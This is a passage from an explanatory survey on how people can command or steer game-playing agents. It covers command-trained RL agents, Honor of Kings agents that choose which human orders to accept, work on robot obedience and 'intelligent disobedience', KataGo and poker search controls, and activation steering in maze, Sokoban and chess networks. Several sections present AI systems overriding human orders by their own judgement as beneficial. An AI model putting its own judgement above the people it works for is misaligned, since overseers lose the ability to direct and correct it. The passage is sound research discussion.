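| None | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Random words added, doubling its length | 81.1% | 75.4% |
| Words shuffled | 77.9% | 75.1% |
| Half the words deleted | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Half the words replaced at random | 56.7% | 59.1% |

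With half the words missing, RED did only about three points better with a good command than with no command. Shuffling the words did less harm, so the agent could often act on them even when their sequence made no sense. Adding words also hurt, even though every word of the original command was still there. The command reader was trained on about 38,600 different commands from the recordings and had no general knowledge of language. The win-only agent's results fell in much the same way, which is further evidence that it was responding to the commands.

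The researchers then invited 30 students to play with four agents in shuffled order and rank them by how well they followed commands. The average ranks were 2.3 for RED, 2.4 for the separate networks, 2.5 for an agent trained on both objectives at once, and 2.8 for the win-only agent. Random ranking would give every agent an average of 2.5 and produce a spread at least this wide nearly half the time. All four agents received about the same number of first places. Xu and colleagues suspect that students favoured whichever agent they tried first, because they often spent a long time with it while learning the game.

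Each student also played two games with each agent, for a total of 60 games per agent. The students won clearly more often with RED than with the separate networks or the jointly trained agent, and about as often as with the win-only agent. The study is therefore better evidence that RED is a strong partner than that people notice its obedience. A player who gives mostly sensible orders may seldom see the two kinds of agent behave differently. Asking the students to give some orders they knew were bad would have made the difference easier to see.

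### One order, eight lost games

Leenders and colleagues ran paired games in MicroRTS, which come closer to showing which order lost a particular game than an average win rate over many commands does. From the same position against coacAI, a scripted program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition, their agent won all eight games when ordered to build light units and lost all eight when ordered to build heavy ones. Against another opponent, an order to build ranged units reduced its record from seven wins in seven games to one in eight.

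These are small numbers from one trained agent, but the contrast is hard to explain except by obedience. The agent built the losing army it was told to build, even though it had practised against coacAI and its reward included winning.

The separate target for each command, which RED lacks, works through a weight λ. If ρ is the share of recent attempts in which the agent carried out a command, training adjusts that command's weight by

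λ ← λ + η(0.8 − ρ)

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, a command that succeeds 60% of the time gains 0.02 in weight at each update, so obeying it counts for more against winning. Once the success rate passes 80%, the weight falls again. The agent then spends no more effort on obedience than the target demands.

Because of how success was measured, the order for "offense" could reach its target without having any effect. The director issued that order only once an army existed, when the agent often met the test anyway. In specially prepared positions with six units, the agent passed all eight trials but advanced equally far under every military order. In games where the order came shortly after the opening, it failed all eight. The director also rarely chose the order, because an order with no effect wins no more games than the default, so the agent had few examples to learn from.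 Leenders and colleagues recommend measuring success during training by comparing games with and without the order, as they did afterwards.

### Agents that choose which orders to follow

Many people would not want a teammate that loses eight games because of one bad order. Two Tencent research teams with many members in common have explored alternatives in Honor of Kings, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) let agents receive orders and decide which ones to accept.

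A player drags a signal onto a small map, for example to call teammates to a dragon. The system turns the signal into a place on a grid of 144 squares, an event and a time limit of 20 seconds. Each agent also proposes an order of its own, based on what strong human players tend to do. A network called the selector then estimates the value of every proposal and picks the best one for that agent. For a proposal that takes T steps to reach its place, the value of the first 20 seconds is

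(reward during the first T steps) + 2 × (reward after arrival)

and later rewards count as well. The reward comes from the game and includes gold, kills, damage to towers and victory. The selector therefore accepts a person's order when it expects the order to help the team more than the other proposals would.

Even when the agent accepts an order, the player controls only where it goes. The agent chooses what to do once it arrives. If a player calls it to the dragon and it finds a better target nearby, it can attack that instead.

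Before adding the selector, Gao and colleagues measured how always obeying orders would affect the win rate. They rewarded agents for moving closer to the location given in their current order, and varied the weight of this reward. A large enough weight brought the completion rate close to 100% but sharply reduced the win rate, because some orders were poor and others got the agent killed. They chose a weight at which the agents completed 82% of orders, about the same share as people do, and still won about half their games against the best existing agents.

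Thirty experienced players then each teamed up with four agents to play against a team of five. The players did not know which kind of teammate they had, and rated each teammate from 1 to 5 after the game.

| Teammates | Win rate, players in top 1% | Win rate, players in top 30% | Overall rating, top 1% | Overall rating, top 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore people's orders | 42% | 23% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
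| Pick an order at random | 28% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Pick the order they value most | 54% | 37% | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The selective agents followed 73% of the orders from the stronger players and 61% of those from the weaker ones. People followed one another's orders about as often, at 75% and 72%. Human teammates therefore normally refuse about a quarter of orders, and the players still rated the selective agents' responses at 4.0 or higher. They rated the random agents slightly higher for responding than the agents that ignored orders, but liked them much less overall, presumably because the random agents lost so often.

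This is good evidence that players who want to win prefer a teammate that uses judgement. It is weaker evidence about players who want something else, because the researchers told participants to win as often as they could and paid them $5 for each game plus $2 for a win. The researchers also did not pair people with an agent that always obeyed. The random agents come closest, but they often carried out someone else's order or their own.

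The selector also evaluates options only by the game's own reward. If a player called a retreat to give a weaker team a chance, the selector would compare the retreat with other ways of gaining gold and towers, and would probably reject it.

### Agents that work for the player's own results

In a second study, *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the agent's goal. They asked 30 players what they wanted from a game, and a high personal score received more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in more of the action, collect more resources and have more highlights.

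Adding the person's results to the agent's reward, the obvious remedy, produced an agent that followed its human partner around for the whole game and won far less often. The agent received credit whenever the person did well, whether or not it had helped.

Gao and colleagues therefore first estimated how well the person would do with ordinary teammates, and rewarded only the improvement:

Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V(s)

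The gain is G − V(s), where G is the person's total reward from position s onwards and V(s) is the expected total with the original agents. If the person would have earned 3 points anyway, the gain is 2 if they earn 5 with the agent's help and 0 if they still earn 3 with the agent alongside. The agent learned, for example, to leave a monster for its partner to kill instead of competing for the reward.

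With the helpful agents, top players' average personal score rose from 8.9 to 10.3 and their overall rating of teammates from 3.1 to 4.2, while their win rate fell from 52% to 46.7%. For the other group, the score rose from 7.4 to 9.1 and the rating from 2.7 to 4.0, while the win rate fell from 34% to 30%. Each group played about 150 games with each type of agent, so either drop could be due to chance, but the researchers expected a small drop, and one also appeared in 10,000 simulated games. Players received the same payment for winning as in the earlier study, which makes their preference for the helpful agents more striking.

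Gao and colleagues also added a threshold, ξ, that sets how much the agent will risk to help its partner. The agent helps when its value function rates the team's position above ξ, and otherwise it plays to win. It always helps at ξ = 0 and never at ξ = 1. In simulated games, raising the threshold increased the win rate and reduced the benefit to the person. Players could use such a setting to show how much winning matters to them, but the researchers did not let them change it in the tests with people.

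These agents worked towards goals that the designers had taken from a survey, and nobody gave them orders. A player who cared about a different goal could not ask for it. Players can clearly enjoy agents that are steered this way.

### When the commander makes mistakes

Whether a machine should follow a mistaken order is an older question in robotics. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give it a mathematical form. A person knows what they want, and a robot can learn about it only from the person's orders. The person sometimes gives the wrong order, and chooses order a with probability proportional to

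exp(Q(a)/β)

where Q(a) is how much the person would value the result. When β is close to 0, the person nearly always gives the best order, and when β is very large, the orders are almost random. The robot considers all the orders so far, estimates what the person wants, and takes the action that seems best for them.

Suppose nine in ten players of the strip game want to win, and value an attack at 2/3 and a retreat at 0. The tenth wants a long game, and values a retreat at 2/3 and an attack at 0. With β = 0.5, a player gives the order that suits them 79% of the time. When a new player calls "retreat", there is a 30% chance that they want a long game and a 70% chance that they want to win and have made a mistake. A unit meant to do what the player wants should therefore attack. If the same player calls "retreat" again in a second game, the chance that they want a long game rises to 62%, and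 the unit should obey.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, because it can always take the ordered action and departs from it only when it expects another to be better for the person. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the first robot can eventually gain over the obedient one, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

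This argument for the selective agents in Honor of Kings seems strong, but it depends on the robot having the right model of what people may want. If the designers of the strip game forgot that anyone might want a long game, the unit would treat every "retreat" as a mistake, however often the player repeated it, and the player would lose two thirds of a point each time. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out things people cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

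An agent trained only to win is an extreme case of the first error, because its reward counts nothing else. Its superior skill at the game does not help, because the agent can correctly predict that a retreat will lose and still be wrong that the player minds losing.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience while their models are poor. A robot can lean towards obedience by ignoring prior assumptions about what people want and choosing whichever wish best explains their orders. In the strip game, a wish for a long game explains "retreat" better than a wish to win does, so the unit obeys the first time, whatever value of β the designers assumed. Any robot that works this way follows a person's first order whenever some wish in its model would make that order the best one.

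This suggests a way to check whether the robot's model leaves out something the person wants. The robot obeys the first few orders regardless, and records how often its model would have led it to follow each order considered alone. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this check prevented most of the harm from a poor model and caused no loss after the trial when the model was good. A game agent could use the same check to notice a player whose orders make no sense as attempts to win.

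### Deciding what counts as harm

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, makes another argument for disobedience, using the example of guide dogs, which refuse to lead a person into traffic. Mirsky argues that most cooperative AI systems are too obedient and that good teammates should be able to refuse an order that is unsafe or defeats its own purpose. Agents trained only to win, however, are not obedient enough.

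*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog's disobedience as a simple game between a leader and a follower. The leader proposes an action, and the follower allows or blocks it. The leader can see which actions reach the goal, but only the follower can see which ones are harmful. The follower earns 1 point for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. Its best strategy is then to allow every harmless action, and the pair will find a safe route to the goal if one exists.

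The follower can also keep earning points indefinitely by blocking harmful proposals in a position where the goal is out of reach. Hornig and Mirsky call this a *safety trap*, in which the person stays safe but makes no progress. A leader who can see a way to the goal can avoid the trap by insisting on it. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the surroundings do not change and that the follower never mistakes a safe action for a harmful one. They have not yet trained agents to play the game.

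To apply this to Dota 2 or the strip game, a designer has to decide what counts as harm. If losing a game counts as harm to the player, the follower will block every order that is likely to lose, even when a parent wants to let a child win. If only harm outside the game counts, the follower will block almost nothing, and the player can lose however they like. Xu and colleagues take roughly the second position. They accept that people disagree about whether robots should always obey, but see little additional social risk in strict obedience when the agent is only playing a video game.

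## Redirecting a finished Go or poker program during play

RED and the MicroRTS agent followed orders that led them to lose because their training had included orders. The strongest Go and poker programs had no such training, but they search before they move, so a person can redirect them without retraining the network by changing what the search maximises or which moves it may consider.

### Asking a Go program for a bigger win

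The player with more points at the end of a game of Go wins. White moves second and receives extra points in compensation, usually 7.5, called *komi*. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, and a half-point win counted the same as a fifty-point win. When it was ahead, it would give up ten points to make the win slightly safer. A person who wanted a bigger win had nothing to adjust, because AlphaGo's value estimate predicted only who would win.

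KataGo, an open-source program that also learned by self-play, predicts the score as well. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that its search maximises the average of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, and sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term, weighted by c, rewards points. In it, b is the width of the board (normally 19), and x₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of the search. The arctangent flattens out, so the program gains little by trying for an enormous win.

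Wu set c to 0.5 at the start of KataGo's main training run and later lowered it to 0.4. At 0.4, gaining one more point near the expected margin is worth about as much as raising the chance of winning by two thirds of a percentage point. The score term can never offset the difference of 2 between a certain win and a certain loss.

Suppose KataGo expects to win by 5 points and is considering three moves. If we ignore the uncertainty about each margin, their values under three settings of c are:

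| Move | Chance of winning | Expected margin | c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = −0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid | 99% | 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Greedy | 97% | 15 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Generous | 98% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.01 |

The program plays the solid move when c is 0, as AlphaGo would, and the greedy one when c is 0.4. A teacher who wanted a beginner to lose narrowly could try a negative c, although Wu does not test one. The program would then play the generous move, giving up a percentage point of its winning chances at the teacher's request, so the program as a whole would be following a command. Because x₀ moves to the new expected margin before every search, the program could keep giving away points each turn until the risk of losing became too great.

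However, the network's predictions would become less reliable as the program's behaviour changed, because they came from games in which both sides played for points. For example, according to KataGo's release notes for version 1.3, earlier networks might value a free extra stone at about 20 points, although it is worth only about 14. They were predicting the average result of self-play, in which the side that was behind took risks and lost another 6 points. The developers therefore trained later networks to estimate the lead separately, as the number of points that would make the game even.

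Predicting the score and who would own each point on the board also made KataGo learn faster. When Wu removed both predictions, the program was 190 Elo points weaker after the same amount of computation, about two days' worth. The ownership predictions could support other requests too. For example, a developer could add a bonus for holding the upper left corner, and the search would already have an estimate of who will own it.

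A person can also ask for a bigger win by giving the network a false komi. KataGo receives the komi as an input, and Wu drew it from a wide range in 5% of the training games. If KataGo is playing Black and a person enters 27.5 instead of 7.5, the program will count the game as won only if it wins by more than 20 points under the real rules. But it may then evaluate a comfortable lead as a losing position and play risky moves that lose the real game.

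### Handicaps, human ranks and forbidden moves

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones. A program that assumes its opponent is equally strong will rate White's position as nearly hopeless and may play badly. KataGo has a setting that makes it play more aggressively in these games. Its developers trained the network with one side searching more than the other, so that it learned to fight weaker versions of itself while those versions learned to play safely. In the release notes, the developers hoped for "much stronger handicap play" but gave no match results. A user can change the setting without retraining, but only because the developers had trained the network to respond to it.

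KataGo can also imitate people. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a separate network, released in July 2024, that learned to predict human moves across ranks and historical periods. This is behaviour cloning with the rank as an extra input. KataGo's notes for version 1.15.0 include a configuration that imitates players of 5 kyu, a middling amateur rank, and users can choose other ranks. In one position, the network predicts that a 20-kyu beginner will simply follow White's last move and that a 9-dan player will strike at a specific weak point, which is also one of the best moves. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can instead choose the professional style of a particular year, as far back as 1800.

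The developers warn that without search, the network's moves resemble a player's first instinct, so it predicts strong players less accurately because they read far ahead. The human network is much stronger when combined with KataGo's usual network and search. KataGo's notes for version 1.15.3 describe a setting that keeps some human style while playing at a "possibly mildly-superhuman" level. The developers estimated this level rather than measuring it in matches, but Jacob and colleagues' experiments with anchored search make it plausible.

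A user who wants a weaker opponent can turn off the search. *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain*, a forum post about a program for studying Go with KataGo, estimates that playing the ordinary network's first choice reaches about 4 dan on the Online-Go server, a strong amateur level. The post also describes another weakened version that plays varied openings and handles urgent fights well. Its main weakness is the endgame, where throwing away a point is a more serious mistake. A setting that weakens a program on average may therefore not weaken it in the way a student would like.

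Users can also restrict KataGo's moves. The request format in Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.1*, software that lets other programs communicate with KataGo, has fields for moves to avoid, moves to allow and settings to override. A player could use the field for moves to avoid to keep KataGo out of a corner. But if the ban covers only the next move, its search may still include lines that enter the corner a turn later, so the ban has to cover KataGo's later moves too, both in the game and in the lines it searches. Since KataGo 1.15.0, users can also change most of the search settings while the program is running.

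### Why a poker style has a price

An equilibrium strategy in poker leaves little room for requests about style. A program playing one bluffs and calls at rates that prevent an opponent from exploiting it, and changing those rates to follow a request can give the opponent an advantage.

Alice and Bob have reached the last round of betting with $100 in the pot. Alice has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and Bob's hand beats only the worthless one. She can bet $100 or check (bet nothing). If she bets, Bob can call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). Alice always bets with the unbeatable hand. Let B be the probability that she bluffs with the worthless one, and C the probability that Bob calls.

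With the unbeatable hand, Alice wins 100 + 100C dollars on average. A bluff wins $100 if Bob folds and loses $100 if he calls, so it earns 100 − 200C. Her average over both hands is

V = ½(100 + 100C) + ½B(100 − 200C) = 50 + 50C + 50B − 100BC

At equilibrium, B and C are both one half and Alice averages $75. If Bob keeps calling half the time, she averages $75 whatever she does with her worthless hands. But if she bluffed every time and Bob noticed, he could call every bet, and her average would fall to $50. If she never bluffed, Bob could fold to every bet, and she would again average $50. Bluffing half the time is the only way she can guarantee herself $75.

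Some games have more than one safe strategy. Leal's experiments showed that one player in Kuhn poker can bluff at a range of rates without becoming exploitable. Where only one rate is safe, asking the program to bluff more or less means asking it to risk being exploited.

A program can still follow the request by fixing Alice's strategy at that decision point and solving the rest of the game around it, for example with counterfactual regret minimisation. Poker players who use solving software call this *node locking*. If Alice must bluff 80% of the time, Bob's best reply is always to call, and she averages $60. The request therefore costs her at most $15 a hand. In full poker, the program could reduce the loss by adjusting its other decisions. A program told to bluff more in the last round might give up more of its worthless hands earlier, leaving fewer to bluff with.

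The same technique can hold the opponent's strategy fixed. Suppose a person tells the program that Bob is timid and calls only 20% of the time. Alice should then bluff with every worthless hand, which raises her average by $15, to $90. But if the person is wrong and Bob calls every bet, she averages only $50, which is $25 less than before she took the advice.

### Trusting advice about an opponent

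Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, limited this risk by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can play anything the rest of the time. The program's strategy in the solution is called a *restricted Nash response*. With p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is the best response to the model, with no protection if the model is wrong.

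With timid Bob as the model, the highest overall rate at which he can call is

0.2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

Alice profits from bluffing only when Bob calls less than half the time. If p is below 0.625, he can still call often enough to keep Alice from profiting from extra bluffs, so her safe rate of one half remains the solution. If p is 0.75, he can call at most 40% of the time, so each bluff earns at least $20 on average and Alice should bluff every time.

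This small game jumps from complete safety to complete trust in the model, but full poker has many intermediate strategies. Johanson and colleagues found that a program could often become much less exploitable while giving up only a little of what it won from the modelled opponent. They also proved that each restricted response makes the best use of its risk. Let ε be the most it can lose relative to equilibrium, v the equilibrium value, and U its average result against the model. The free part of the opponent's strategy already does as much harm as possible, so in the modified game the response earns

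pU + (1 − p)(v − ε)

Another strategy with a worst-case loss of at most ε would earn at least v − ε against that free part. If it also earned more than U against the model, it would earn more than the restricted response in the modified game, which is impossible because the restricted response is the best reply there.

The researchers tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes. They chose p so that each response could lose about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the worst case, measured in a simplified version of the game. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750. These are some of the results, in the same unit:

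| Opponent modelled | Best response, against that opponent | Best response, average against eight programs | Restricted response, against that opponent | Restricted response, average against eight programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

A program close to equilibrium won only 36, 93 and 41 against these three opponents and averaged 56 against all eight. The best responses won far more from the opponents they were built for but lost to most of the others. The restricted responses kept a good part of that gain and still won on average, so they are a sensible way to use advice that may be wrong.

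Poker strategies tailored to a particular opponent are too slow to compute in the middle of a hand. Johanson and colleagues took up to a day to compute each one, and typically built the model of the opponent from five million observed hands. But several can be prepared in advance. They prepared four and had a program switch between them according to its results. This program won more than a near-equilibrium program did against two competition entrants that had not been used in the preparation. A person could choose the strategy instead, by telling the program which kind of opponent it faced.

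Telling the program that Bob is timid is an informative command, and p sets how much to trust it. Someone who wants more bluffing for its own sake has to fix Alice's strategy and accept the risk.

### Pluribus and its biased strategies

Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, already contains something that looks like a style control. Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested it over 10,000 hands against five elite professionals at a time. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, a very high rate at this level. (The big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets.) Pluribus first used self-play with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation to compute a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, it searches for a better strategy for the current situation.

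The search often has to stop before the end of the hand. Each remaining player can then choose to continue with the blueprint or with a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes creating each bias by multiplying the relevant probability by 5 and rescaling. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased towards raising has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, so it folds 9% of the time, calls 23% and raises 68%.

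These four strategies are meant to keep Pluribus balanced by making its search account for opponents who change their behaviour. If the search modelled opponents as always continuing in the same way, it might choose an unbalanced plan that a real opponent could exploit. Pluribus has no setting that lets a person ask for aggressive play, and it does not adapt to its opponents' habits.

A developer could turn the same calculation into a style parameter by having the program play one of the biased strategies. In the game with Alice and Bob, multiplying the weight of a bluff by 5 raises its probability from 50% to 83%. If Bob responded by always calling, Alice would average $58 instead of $75. A factor of 1.5 would raise the probability to 60%, and her average could fall no lower than $70. In six-player poker, nobody can calculate the cost as precisely, because an equilibrium strategy does not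 protect a player from losing with more than two players.

A developer could also intervene more precisely in Pluribus. Its designers chose by hand which raise sizes it considers, so someone who wanted smaller bets could remove the large ones. When an opponent makes an unexpected bet, Pluribus searches again from the start of the betting round but keeps the probabilities of its own earlier actions fixed for the hand it actually holds. A developer could use similar code to fix a requested action and recompute the rest of the strategy.

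The poker program would have to follow the request for every hand it might be holding, not only its actual hand, or its raises would reveal what it held. Pluribus normally avoids giving its hand away by working out a strategy for every possible hand before it acts. An opponent who heard the request could still take advantage of it, so a poker player might do better to make such requests in private.

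### New rules and old weaknesses

Changes to the search work less well when the network's knowledge no longer fits the game. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) studied nine changes to the rules of chess and trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps on each one.

One of the variants bans castling, a move that takes the king to safety. The ordinary AlphaZero could obey that ban at once if a person removed castling from its legal moves. But as with the ban on attacking in the strip game, its value estimates would then be too optimistic about a king stuck in the centre. Searching further ahead could correct only some of these errors.

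Torpedo chess, in which pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, would cause more trouble. A network trained on ordinary chess has had no training with these extra moves, so it would undervalue pawns that are close to becoming queens. The new rule also makes the first move worth more. In games with a minute per move, White scored 54.0% in Torpedo chess and 50.8% in ordinary chess. These results come from newly trained programs and do not measure how badly the original program would have played under the new rule.

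KataGo can switch between the rules it was trained on without retraining. Wu varied the komi, the board size and some of the rules about repetition and capture from game to game in training, and gave the network the current rules as input. Its policy is therefore conditioned on the rules, but a rule outside that range would still require new training.

Retraining does not always bring the change that people want either. Go programs far stronger than any human have a weakness that can be exploited by specially trained opponents that are not good players in general. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) examined three attempts to remove this weakness from KataGo or programs like it. One added examples of the weakness to the training games, another trained the program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and the third used a different kind of network.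 Some of the resulting programs defended well against opponents they had already met, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly by exploiting variations of the same weakness. Longer searches made the programs harder to beat but did not solve the problem.

Later work has continued to change the network. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the usual design with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to better relate distant parts of the board. It significantly reduced the success rate of one known attack from an average of 70.44%. KataGo's public training run also began switching to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Tseng and colleagues' transformer-based program also had the weakness, so neither change should count as a fix until it withstands attacks by newly trained opponents.

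Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the mistake. Programs such as KataGo cannot take that explanation as input, and a person who wanted to enforce it through the search would first have to write code that recognised every form of the danger.

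## Redirecting a finished network by editing its activations

Some agents pass the position through a single network and play the move it outputs, with no search that a person could adjust. To redirect such an agent without retraining it, a person has to change the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers have tried this with agents that solve mazes, push boxes, and play chess and football.

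### Reading and changing the numbers

Suppose a network for the strip game has two activations just before its output, and their values are h = (3, 1) when the units stand side by side. The last layer gives each move a score (ignoring "hold"):

attack = h₁ − h₂, retreat = h₂

The scores are 2 for attacking and 1 for retreating. Softmax converts them to probabilities of e²/(e² + e¹) = 73% for attacking and 27% for retreating.

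A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that a person adds to the activations. Adding v = (0, 1) gives (3, 2), which reverses the scores, so the unit retreats 73% of the time. Adding 2v raises this to 95%. The network's weights do not change, and the old behaviour returns when the person stops adding v.

The hard part is finding v. One method averages the activations in each of two kinds of situation and subtracts one average from the other. Another trains a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, whether the unit will retreat. If the probe predicts well, a researcher can try its weights as a steering vector, but they may not change the unit's behavior. Suppose a third activation always rises before a retreat but the last layer doesn't use it. A probe could predict retreats perfectly from that activation, yet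 adding to it would have no effect.

### Moving the cheese

The researchers who trained the CoinRun agents also trained networks to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When it is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner, a case of goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of one such network that tracks the cheese.

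Halfway through, this network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye for mazes with the cheese in different places, and found eleven in which the high values followed the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

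Next, they chose a square in the maze and, at the matching point on the grid, set a single activation out of 32,768 to 5.5 by hand. The agent often went towards that square, and in some mazes it ignored the real cheese to do so.

Mini and colleagues took the direct path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the correct moves. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. They did not report how often the agent reached the square. On a ten-step path with a mean of 0.65, it would make ten correct moves in a row only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. The researchers had removed the cheese for this test, so the agent gave up no reward by complying.

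The agent was harder to steer toward squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network probably also represents the cheese's location in activations that weren't edited.

The team also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it made no difference. A vector for the top-right corner worked when added but not when subtracted, so steering vectors do not always work in both directions.

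The cheese vector worked in a second maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first. Subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edit seems to have given the network incorrect information about the maze, much as a false komi gives KataGo incorrect information about the score, and may not have changed what the agent seeks.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

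In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agents in these studies were trained by reinforcement learning and use no outside search. Their network carries activations over from one move to the next, and these activations can hold a plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on each layer's 32 activations for each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Each could also predict that the event would never happen. Together, the predictions formed routes that connected boxes to targets. The researchers could see the network start with a short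 route, then replace it with a longer one when the short one was blocked.

They then inserted their own plans by adding a probe's weights for the desired answer to the activations at a square. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

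| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | With a random vector | Box takes the long route | With a random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that a person can make the agent follow a worse plan without preventing it from finishing the task. However, the levels were easy, and each had an alternative plan built in. The 200 levels of each type were made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

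Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a similar edit on ordinary hard levels. If p is the list of probe weights for a direction, they changed the activations by just enough to raise that direction's score to a target α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) · p/‖p‖²

With p = (1, 2) and h = (3, 1), the score is 5. The formula raises it to 10 by adding (1, 2) to h, which gives (4, 3). The method also sets the scores of the other directions to zero.

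Edits to a box's direction worked 49% of the time, and edits to the agent's own direction only 7%. When success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without leaving the box obviously stuck, the rates were 82.5% and 20.7%. If α was too high, the agent moved at random.

The failures matter for anyone who wants to give the agent orders, because box edits seemed to work only when the push would not leave the box obviously stuck. When the researchers stopped editing partway through a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. It would take a detour but tended not to make a losing push. This may be a side effect of the method, because the researchers edited only one square at a time, and the activations for the other squares still held the old plan.

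A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), got better results by not using probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold planned paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. By the more generous measure, writing directly into the box channels worked 86% of the time, and into the agent channels 53%. The researchers concluded that the earlier probes had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, like the third activation in the strip game.

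Edits to the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time. Editing the plan is still more useful, because the agent then works out the remaining moves itself, whereas a person who overwrites every action is playing the game for the agent.

### Inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, normally searches, but its network also plays well without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version of the network with 109 million weights, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network has.

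Researchers gave the network puzzles with one winning line and replaced the activations for one square at a time with values from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers typically cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential unrelated square cut it only to about 37%. The network therefore represents moves it has yet to make, but this edit only makes the correct move less likely and does not let a person select another.

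Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, came closer to steering. They worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output was a different, usually quieter move. The late layers increasingly favoured safer play over aggression. When the researchers edited the activations to counter this tendency, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

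This suggests that a person could ask for bolder chess from a network that wasn't trained to take a style parameter. But bold play was correct in every one of these puzzles, and in an ordinary game the same edit might make the network lose pieces for nothing.

Stopping the network before its final layers also provides a crude difficulty setting. In the researchers' tournament, the full network was rated 2,268, compared with 1,670 without its last layer and 1,117 without its last three.

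Most work on AlphaZero has explored what people can learn from the network rather than how they can steer it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes extracting chess concepts from the network and teaching them to four top grandmasters, who became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose.

### Computing the edit from a reward

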